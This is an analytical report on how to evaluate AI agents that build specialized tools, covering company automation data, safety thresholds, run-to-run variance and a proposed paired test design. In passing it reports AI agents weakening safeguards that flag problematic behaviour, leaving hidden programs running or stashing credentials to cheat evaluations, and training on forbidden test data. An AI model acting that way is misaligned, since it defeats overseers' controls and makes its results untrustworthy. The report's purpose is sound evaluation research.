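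The five failures therefore matter for ordinary building as well as research. Someone who wants a fraud detector needs an agent that will test the detector on realistic data, abandon a design that isn't working and follow instructions, even if it doesn't know what NeurIPS would publish. An agent that fails at these things can build the wrong tool even when every technique it needs is in a textbook.

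Applying a known method can also be difficult. In ReproBAIT, Claude Opus 5 built a good equivalent of ProteinMPNN even when it had only the abstract, but Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO even with the whole paper. The models and tasks both differed, so the contrast doesn't have a single explanation. One possible reason is that small errors may be harder to find in SDPO, which changes how a model learns from its own attempts, than in ProteinMPNN, which learns from a fixed set of correct examples. If so, evaluators can't assume that an agent can use a method just because it has been published.

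The importance of invention also depends on what people expect agents to speed up. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the shadow evaluations, applies Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow parts of a job limit the whole. If agents do a share a of the work s times faster, the overall speedup is:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − a) + a ÷ s]

If agents do half of a research project 100 times faster and people do the rest at the usual speed, the whole project is only about twice as fast. If agents do 95% of the work on a routine specialized tool, also 100 times faster, the tool is finished about 17 times faster. Both shares are invented, but they show how agents could make little difference to the pace of discovery while making specialized tools much quicker to build.

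An AI system's failure to invent new methods gives some reassurance about the danger of harmful tools that no known method could produce, but none about those that a competent engineer could build from published work. Invention is also relevant to judging generality, but it is a very high standard, since most human engineers have never devised a new training method. By Chollet's definition, an agent could show intelligence by efficiently learning to handle an unfamiliar problem, even if it used only old techniques.

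The limit also moves as people publish new methods. Neither agent in the original InnovationEval trial devised a method close to SDPO. Once the SDPO paper was available for training, GPT-6 Astra could use part of the method, and it scored higher than either earlier agent.

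## Company records and official risk thresholds

Trials like InnovationEval cover only a few research questions. AI companies have records of many more tasks, because their researchers hand work to agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents finished such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the main figures.

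| Task | Period | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

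These were real jobs that somebody wanted done, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But nobody designed them as a test, so the percentages are harder to interpret than they look.

### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI explained its methods in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It took a random 2% of researchers' conversations with agents from January through July and grouped the tasks by how long each would probably take a person. An AI agent then judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures, so some of these details may have changed.

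Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose a fifth of the outcomes are uncertain and agents succeed at 46% of the rest. The true success rate could be from 37%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. This uncertainty is probably a bigger problem for building tools than for doing tasks. A researcher can see right away whether an agent restarted a crashed job, but a program that prepares training data may run for weeks before anyone notices that it drops some examples.

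Counting only unaided successes also leaves out much of what agents contribute. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. These assisted successes matter to a company that wants faster research, but they are weak evidence that an agent could build a system alone.

The biggest difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 70% on routine tasks and 10% on unusual ones. If 22% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 60%, the overall rate becomes 46%. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the whole rise from March to October without any improvement in the agents.

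The success rate could also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers who trust their agents more give them harder work. OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation may have affected its figures. Agents improved on many fixed benchmarks over the same months, so better models probably explain part of the rise, but the records can't show how much.

### Doing and building in the same records

Monitoring a training run is mostly doing a task directly, because the monitoring stops if the agent stops. Writing code that runs models for users is closer to building a tool, because the code keeps working after the agent has left. At first sight, then, OpenAI's agents seem much better at doing tasks than at building tools, which is the reverse of what researchers found in most of the game experiments.

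Two numbers are not enough to support that conclusion. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as in kind, and OpenAI's code has to fit into a large existing system that many people depend on. By contrast, in Singularity-Bench, an agent could write a server for one model and one kind of user, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat mature human software. Some tool building may also be counted under other labels. For example, an agent asked to monitor a run might write a small program that raises an alarm when the error rate jumps, and OpenAI could reasonably label that work as monitoring.

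Other records show that researchers value the agents but don't show what the agents produce. The median researcher's daily use was worth a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the median respondent in a survey of 101 people was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to leading agents for three months. However, people OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment. They credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

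### A list of the tasks in AI research

Knowing what a success rate covers requires a list of the work that AI research involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes one modeled on O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. The closest O*NET entry to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analyzing problems "involving computer hardware and software." Epoch AI's list has more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories. Epoch AI split a task in two if it thought AI might automate the parts at very different times.

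The categories make it easier to see what a benchmark leaves out. The table applies them to PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train a small model to do well on one test.

| Category | What it includes | Who does it in PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, continue or fund | The designers, except for when to stop |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | The agent |
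| Build | Code and datasets | The agent |
| Run | Training, testing and operating models | The agent |
| Analyze | Results of experiments and behavior of models | The agent, using a test the designers chose |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Nobody, since only the model counts |

A perfect score on PostTrainBench would therefore be little evidence of ability in the first and last categories. Shadow evaluations, in which agents wrote whole papers, covered more of the categories. Many of the agents' mistakes in these evaluations were bad decisions about what to continue.

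Epoch AI also rated how far current AI had automated each task, on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 2, AI speeds up parts of the work while a person mostly leads. At 4, it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and a list based on human jobs would miss that progress.

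The list doesn't measure the ability to build specialized systems separately. Building a warning system for a hospital would draw on all six categories, from deciding that the hospital needs one to writing instructions for the staff. The "Build" category covers both a finished tool and a script that a researcher runs once and deletes. An agent could do well in every category on separate projects without building one tool from start to finish.

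OpenAI used the list in September to sort the text its agents produced. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, agents were producing more text in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, because a one-sentence decision can cancel a project with a million words of code.

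### Measuring automation across a whole company

In March 2026, researchers proposed that AI companies also track broader signs of automation. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff. Another is how a company's researchers divide their time. If they write less code and spend more time checking agents' work, automation has changed their jobs even if benchmark scores stay the same. A third is how often AI systems subvert the people or safeguards meant to control them.

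Each of these would provide information that a benchmark can't, though none is easy to interpret. A company's capital share could rise because agents have replaced engineers or because chips have become more expensive. Subversion incidents are more directly informative. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A score for building software would not reveal that kind of change, and might even rise if the software ran faster afterwards.

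Anthropic published a measure of this broader kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, which is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic weights tasks by how much working time people would need to do them, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

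Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks its staff delegated. If researchers delegated half their work, measured in hours, and agents finished 46% of it, agents would have completed 23% of all their work. The two companies could therefore be at about the same stage or at quite different ones.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that benchmarks aren't enough to track automated AI research, and that the other evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

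### What the companies' thresholds require

Companies need this evidence for their safety frameworks as well as their public reports. A safety framework lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The three leading American developers' frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised in April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (revised in February 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised in September 2025). The companies revise these documents often, so the wording may change.

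The table paraphrases the thresholds for AI research, biology and cyberattacks in those versions. The last column is an interpretation. "Required" means a model could hardly reach the threshold without building systems. "Counts" means the threshold depends on a result, and building a tool would be one way for the model to achieve it.

| Company | Threshold | What a model would have to do | Building specialized systems |
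|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI research, High | Help each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would | Required |
| OpenAI | AI research, Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown by superhuman research ability or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 | Required |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Counts |
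| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process using laboratory equipment | Counts |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Counts |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Required for the first, counts for the second |
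| Anthropic | Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level teams in fields such as AI | Required |
| Anthropic | Known biological and chemical weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Counts |
| Anthropic | New biological and chemical weapons | Significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes | Counts |
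| Google DeepMind | AI research, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | Counts |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, automation | Fully automate any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost | Required |
| Google DeepMind | Biological and similar weapons | Help people with low to moderate resources enough to add severe harm | Counts |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Help with major attacks enough to add severe harm | Counts |

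Anthropic's February 2026 version has no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but the company tests its models' ability to carry them out and restricted one model in April because of that ability.

Building matters most in the thresholds for AI research, because AI researchers build AI systems. But these thresholds mostly concern successor models and whole research programs. A model could build excellent specialized tools for biology or finance and still be far from replacing a team at Google. A system that could replace such a team, however, could presumably also train a small protein model.

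None of the biology thresholds mentions building a tool, but they depend on the help a person gets, so a harmful tool that a model wrote should count as much as harmful advice. A company could still follow the wording while testing only advice, which is presumably one reason the Frontier Model Forum recommended tests in which agents reconstruct biological tools.

Whether a tool counts can also depend on the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a model's help against the tools people had in 2021. ProteinMPNN came out in 2022, so an agent that rebuilds it adds to what people could do in 2021 but not to what they can do today. A fixed date keeps the standard from weakening as new tools appear, but a company could in principle count a copy of a free program as additional help. ProteinMPNN would not necessarily help a novice make a weapon, however.

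### The evidence on AI research

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In an assessment published in May, METR (2026) judged that this evidence didn't adequately support the report's conclusion about the risk. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty estimating how much AI speeds them up. It also objected that the argument neglected the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

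Anthropic later stated in a system card (a document describing a model's tests and safeguards) that the overall research speedup from its Mythos model was "well short of" twofold. To reach that conclusion, the company had to estimate how much a change in its researchers' productivity would change the pace of AI progress. That estimate is uncertain because research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when agents write experiments faster.

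Estimates of how much more productive researchers must be for progress to double vary widely. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed about 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the figure at around five, and Redwood Research read a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying around eight. Anthropic thought doubling would take roughly ten times the improvement it had observed, which Redwood Research treated as about fortyfold.

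A simple rule shows how much depends on this. Let u be the increase in researchers' productivity, and suppose that

speed of progress = u^a

where a is smaller when other limits, such as computing power, matter more. Each estimate then implies a value of a, and with it a prediction for researchers who are four times as productive.

| Source of the estimate | Productivity needed to double progress | Implied a | Progress if researchers are 4 times as productive |
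|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 0.55 | 2.2 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understood it | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times as fast |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times as fast |

The formula is only an illustration, and the sources don't all define productivity the same way. Still, people who agreed on how much agents had helped could disagree about whether progress had doubled.

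The amount of code agents write can overstate how much they raise productivity. In its July note, METR considers the possibility that agents speed up low-stakes code more than twentyfold, but that this code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. With a twentyfold speedup, the value of that work would be multiplied by one to four. Agents can therefore build many small tools without making research much faster.

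METR later tried to measure the pace of progress more directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That goes a little further than METR's estimate, because progress on clearly defined tasks may not extend to vaguer ones.

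METR had unusually good access, but readers can't fully check the reasoning behind its conclusion about AI research because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions may be justified, since Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers.

### Decisions on biology and cyberattacks

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the biology threshold for known weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Tests of tool building could help most at the higher, new-weapons threshold, since experts planning something new are more likely to need a tool that doesn't exist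 yet. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release with ReproBAIT, which measures the easier job of copying existing tools.

On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, and the company moved work on the model into more secure research environments. Within a week, the share of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models had fallen by another 59%, according to OpenAI's September report. Researchers used most of the freed computing power on other models, so the total in the workloads OpenAI analyzed hardly changed.

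The UK AI Security Institute published outside evidence on the same question in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research to find one. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

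This was an outcome test in which the models could write whatever software they needed. A model that wrote a program for part of the attack got the same credit as one that did the work one command at a time. That is a strength for deciding whether such an attack is possible, and it supports the objection that outcome tests already include tool building.

The test supports only limited conclusions about real companies because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. These conditions have little to do with the difference between doing tasks and building tools, which would remain even if the institute repeated the test with active defenders.

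A successful break-in doesn't show whether the model has written software that could attack other networks without the model's help. If it has, closing a malicious customer's account would no longer help. A break-in also doesn't show how much a second attack would cost. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, but a reusable program might cost almost nothing to run again.

An outcome test is harder to interpret when the model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never compromised the network. Its score would be the same whether it lacked the skill to do so by any method or could have built useful tools with more time and practice on similar networks.

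## What existing evaluations leave unmeasured, and how to measure it

To find out whether a model that fails at a task could still build something that succeeds, evaluators have to use the same cases to score both the model's own work and the systems it builds. Few studies do this, but *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) comes close. It tested models on 100 short games that keep moving while the model thinks. In one, the model has to enter a code by clicking the keys of a keyboard that rotates on the screen. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games when it could only use the mouse and keyboard. When it could also run code, it passed 31%, partly by writing scripts that found moving targets and clicked them within a fifth of a second.

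The table compares this study with the main evaluations described so far.

| Evaluation | Does the agent choose to build? | Does it find its own data? | Does it define the score? | Is the product tested without its builder? | Is the builder's direct score reported? | Is total cost reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, video games | No | By playing | No | Yes | On 31 tasks | No, only time and token limits |
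| Aggarwal and Welleck, short games | Yes | By playing | No | No | Yes | For direct play |
| Lou and colleagues, text games | No | By playing | No | Yes | Yes | Running cost only |
| Aguilar Martín, Connect Four | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank and colleagues, PostTrainBench | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, RLE-Bench | Rarely | From a simulator | No | Yes | Only on other tasks | Agent's cost |
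| Zhou and colleagues, Singularity-Bench | No | No | No | Yes | No | Model fees and chip-hours |
| Muthupandiyan and colleagues, ReproBAIT | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Owen and Bye, InnovationEval | No | No | No | Yes | No | Chip-hours |
| Kirgis and colleagues, shadow evaluations | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| UK AI Security Institute, simulated network | Yes | By exploring | No | No | No | Yes |

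There is little evidence on whether an agent would notice that a system was worth building and then build a good one. When agents were free to decide whether to build, nobody scored the product separately, and testers who did score it separately had nearly always told the agent to build it. Evaluators could test for both by telling an agent to prepare for 100,000 cases without mentioning software, then repeating the run with an instruction to build. If only the second run produces a good system, the agent can build one but lacks the judgment to do so without being told.

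Aggarwal and Welleck's study doesn't measure whether Astra's scripts work on new layouts without Astra. This may be easy to test, because their games can generate new layouts and they could run the scripts on those with Astra switched off. Any script that still passed would be a finished product, while the others would be aids that Astra had to supervise.

Testers have good reason to define the score themselves, since they can't compare agents scored on different measures. But they could let the agent choose its own measure during development and keep an official one hidden. If the agent's system scored 90 on its own measure and 60 on the official one, the agent would have misjudged what the job required.

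The cost column matters because systems with similar scores can differ widely in cost. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 21.4% for under $35 in model fees, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 23.2% for $600 to $750. Hardware can also cost more than model fees. Testing Claude Opus 5.5 on Singularity-Bench cost $425 in fees, but each agent also used about 350 chip-hours. Even at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues give for an older chip, the hardware would cost about $900 to $1,050.

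METR (July 2026) noted that most benchmarks of AI research also report no human baseline, or report one only for 8 or 40 hours of work.

### How much identical runs differ

Even a complete row in the table would be of little use if the score changed a lot on a second try. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this variation by running agents 584 times on one machine-learning job. The agent received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then tested the final program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the chance that the program would rate a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original program scored 0.7148.

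The main experiment tested six combinations of model and harness, with 52 runs of each under fixed settings. Excluding runs that broke the rules, the six average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Within a typical combination, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a run tends to fall from the average) was 0.0107. A single run's score therefore depended more on chance than on the combination used. If researchers compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker combination would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

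A standard approximation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference reliably:

runs of each = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

For one pair of harnesses, the difference was 0.0067 and the standard deviation was 0.0104, so detecting the difference would take about 39 runs of each. Most of the evaluations in the table ran each arrangement one to five times.

The best score also rises with the number of attempts, so a claim about the best a model can do is incomplete unless it includes that number and the budget. A typical single attempt scored 0.7412, while the best of three typically scored 0.7493 and the best of ten 0.7548. The best of all 302 runs that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

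Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, which reached up to 0.8293. Five of the ten had trained on flights they were supposed to use only for checking. Their programs still did well on flights from the following year, so the extra data had probably made them better. A fair comparison of agents should exclude those runs, but an assessment of danger should still consider them, because a malicious user wouldn't follow the rule.

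The other programs' average improvement over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092 on the following year's flights, and 33 of 446 did worse than the original. The hidden test came from the same year as the data the agents used for checking, so it overstated how useful the programs would be later.

It takes even more runs to show that a model can't build something. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, then

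chance of n failures in a row = (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above 63%, while 52 in a row rule out rates above about 6%.

The flight experiment covers one task and a few open-weight models, so the exact figures won't apply everywhere. But Qiu and colleagues also found large differences between runs. When they had a model write game-playing programs four times per task, the worst run averaged 28.66% progress and the best 65.21%.

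### A paired design

The following design would fill most of the gaps in the table by testing one model in three ways and comparing it with the best existing system.

1. Evaluators choose a task and collect two sets of cases. Agents may practice on one set, while the other stays hidden for the final test.
2. The model does the hidden cases unaided, with no code or tools.
3. The same model does them again, free to write code and use any existing tools it can find. It gets the practice cases and as much preparation time as the builder in the next step. Evaluators record whether it decides to build anything.
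4. In a separate session, the same model builds a system for the task. When time runs out, evaluators freeze the system, copy it to a clean machine and test it on the hidden cases with the builder switched off.
5. An engineer adapts the best existing specialized system to the same task and limits, and evaluators test it on the same cases.
6. Evaluators record what each arrangement cost to prepare and to run, including failed attempts, hardware and human help.

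The model in step 3 gets the practice cases, which avoids the uneven preparation in the game experiments. If the best existing system is free to download, the model may use it, and the model's score shows whether it can do so.

Switching off the builder is difficult. In one attack that Zhou and colleagues tried on their benchmark, an agent left a hidden program running, which supplied answers during the final test. In another, an agent saved login details so that its product could consult an outside model. Their defenses include stopping everything the agent has started and keeping a log that the agent can't edit. Some products, such as a customer-service agent, need a language model. For these, evaluators should name the permitted model in advance and count its fees as part of the product's running cost.

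Comparisons between models also need a common starting point. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which models tried to speed up the training of an image classifier. Claude Fable 5 started from the record program, which took 1.98 seconds. Two other models couldn't improve on that program, so the testers gave them one that took 2.59 seconds. The same percentage improvement would mean different things from those two starting points.

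The size of the budget can also change how agents rank. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a prompt or harness whose output would score well with an AI judge. The judge's preferences were hidden, and agents learned them from a limited budget of scores. Fable 5 did best when scores were scarce, but at the largest budget it stopped improving and finished near the older Opus 4.6. Evaluators should therefore repeat the building step with at least two budgets.

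### A worked example

Suppose the task has 100 hidden cases, and the owner of the best existing system keeps it private. All the scores below are invented.

| What does the hidden cases | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model unaided | 40 |
| The model, free to use code and existing tools | 62 |
| The product, with its builder switched off | 70 |
| The best existing specialized system | 80 |

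Code and tools add 22 points to the model's own work. The product beats the free agent by 8 points, and the share of the gap between the unaided model and the best system that it closes is

(70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 75%

The free agent closes 55% of the same gap. A test of the unaided model would have underestimated what its user could get by 30 points. Keeping the best system private would offer limited protection, because anyone with the model could get most of the benefit. If the product had scored 50 instead of 70, testing only the product would have underestimated the free agent by 12 points.

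The 8-point lead might still be luck. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, each arrangement would need 16 × (6 ÷ 8)² = 9 runs by the earlier formula. Percentages like the 75% are also unreliable when the gap is small. If the unaided model scored 78 and the best system 80, one more correct answer would close half the gap.

Now suppose the free agent costs $1 per case and the product costs $100. The product still leads by 8 points and closes 75% of the gap, but running the 100 cases costs $10,000 instead of $100, or about $1,240 for each extra correct answer. With the product's budget, the free agent could try every case 100 times. If answers are easy to check, it might beat the product that way, so evaluators should also test the free agent with that budget.

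It matters whether the $10,000 is for building the product or for running it. If nearly all of it was spent on building, the product would start to pay for itself after about 10,000 cases, by the break-even formula given earlier, and would cost 10 cents per case after 100,000. If each case costs $100 to run, more use doesn't lower the cost per case.

A high price puts a dangerous capability out of reach for some users but not for a well-funded group, and the price may fall. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The harness can also account for part of a large cost difference. In one of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's comparisons, the same model did the same job for $0.08 through one harness and $1.86 through another, mostly because the provider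 could reuse earlier computation only in the cheaper one.

### Controls for memory, cheating and luck

Much of a good product's quality may come from a solution the model saw in training. In April 2026, METR raised this concern about the nanoGPT speedrun, since models may have learned relevant ideas from the contest's code or from published papers. Muthupandiyan and colleagues searched an agent's code and records for signs of recall, but such searches catch only some cases.

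A stronger control gives the agent two versions of the task, one familiar and one with a changed rule that makes the usual solution fail. In Snake, for example, the changed version might let the snake leave one edge of the screen and reappear at the opposite edge, but only while it has eaten an odd number of apples. If people find the two versions about equally hard but the agent's score drops from 70 to 45, memory probably explains much of the difference. Evaluators measuring generality should rely more on the 45, while those measuring danger should keep both scores.

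Rules alone don't prevent cheating. Many agents broke PostTrainBench's rules by training on its test questions. It's safer to keep the answers on another machine and return only scores. Some cheating happens inside the product. In the flight experiment, five programs used information from the whole batch of flights they were scoring, so each prediction depended on the other flights. Evaluators can detect this by changing the other cases in a batch and checking whether the prediction changes. They should also read the winning product's code before comparing scores, since the highest score is often the most suspicious.

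To control for luck, evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance and report all of them. This would have exposed the reruns that inflated results in InnovationEval. They can choose the best product using the practice cases, then score it once on the hidden ones. In the flight experiment, choosing this way worked almost as well as choosing with the hidden test. Evaluators should then repeat the whole building process, because retesting one product can show that it works but not that the model can make another.

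### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks

Evaluators can't ask an agent to build a working tool for a biological attack, so they need a harmless task that requires similar skills. ReproBAIT, for example, tests whether an agent can train a protein-design tool from a paper, which takes many of the skills needed to train a more dangerous tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think these skills may also help an agent design new tools, although they tested only whether agents could copy existing ones.

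The result carries over best when the two tasks offer similar data and feedback. A good ReproBAIT score is therefore weak evidence about a tool that would need unpublished measurements and weeks of laboratory testing. Cyberattacks are easier to imitate because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. The hidden-preference task used by Girit and colleagues is cheap to run and harmless, but it gives feedback almost immediately. It can test whether an agent uses a limited number of experiments well, but not whether the agent can do biology.

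Evaluators could use harmless tasks to check how well results carry over from one task to another. They might create ten that vary in subject, amount of data and speed of feedback, then see whether an agent's scores on nine predict its score on the tenth. If they don't, there is little reason to expect them to predict its score on a dangerous task. Even if they do, the prediction is still uncertain, because the dangerous task may differ in some way that none of the ten captures. Muthupandiyan and colleagues say a fuller study would need about ten times as many tools as their three, and suggest setting the standard for success in advance.

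Evaluators can also give the agent all the training data, then a tenth of it, then a hundredth. If the tool it builds stops working at a tenth, the same model would probably struggle to build a similar tool for which even less data exists. This would be more informative than a single score with perfect data, though it wouldn't give an exact threshold for a dangerous tool.

A stand-in that looks too much like the real task may trigger a model's safeguards, as ReproBAIT apparently did with Claude Fable 5. Developers can help by turning off the relevant filters for trusted evaluators. They should then report the result with safeguards on separately, since it shows what an ordinary user could get.

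Building a tool is also only part of causing harm. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps." Someone might build an excellent design tool with a model's help and then fail in the laboratory, or they might get help with the laboratory work from someone else. Success on a stand-in is therefore a reason to examine the remaining steps, but it doesn't prove that a model could enable an attack. Failure on one stand-in doesn't rule out the danger either, because the person might not need that tool.

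### Whether the design costs too much

Testing every model repeatedly and in several ways could be expensive, though the cost varies greatly with the task. Aguilar Martín's Connect Four experiment cost 14 cents. The flight job cost roughly $2 for three attempts and $8 for ten, not counting the time needed to check the results. The 72 main attempts in ReproBAIT cost about $1,500 in total.

At the other extreme, OpenRSI, a project that tests agents on developing large AI models, lists sample tasks that need 5,815 to 20,864 hours on a high-end chip per run. At $2.50 to $3 an hour, each run would cost about $14,500 to $63,000. Twenty runs of the largest task would cost more than $1 million.

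Most of that expense comes from building and repetition. Pairing usually adds little, because someone who already runs a building test only has to test the same model directly as well. In Aggarwal and Welleck's study, GPT-6 Astra's direct attempts cost an average of $4.50 each, or $450 for 100 games. To limit the expense, evaluators can do most of their repeated runs on small tasks and save large tasks for models that do well on the small ones.

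The number of runs should also depend on the claim. One carefully checked success shows that a model can build a tool, so a team assessing danger can stop there. The team needs many more runs to argue that the model can't, or to rank two similar models.

Large developers have enough compute to run even the versions that need a lot of it. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older chip to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. A single run of OpenRSI's largest sample task would take less than a tenth of that, even if an hour on the newer chip it uses equals three on the older one.

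Outside evaluators have much less computing power, and expert time may limit them even more, because somebody has to adapt the existing system, read the winning code and decide whether a suspicious result is cheating. It therefore makes sense to save the full design for tasks where the result could change a decision, such as whether to release a model or restrict a tool. For most existing building benchmarks, the easiest useful addition is the builder's own score on the same cases, because the cases and the scoring software already exist.
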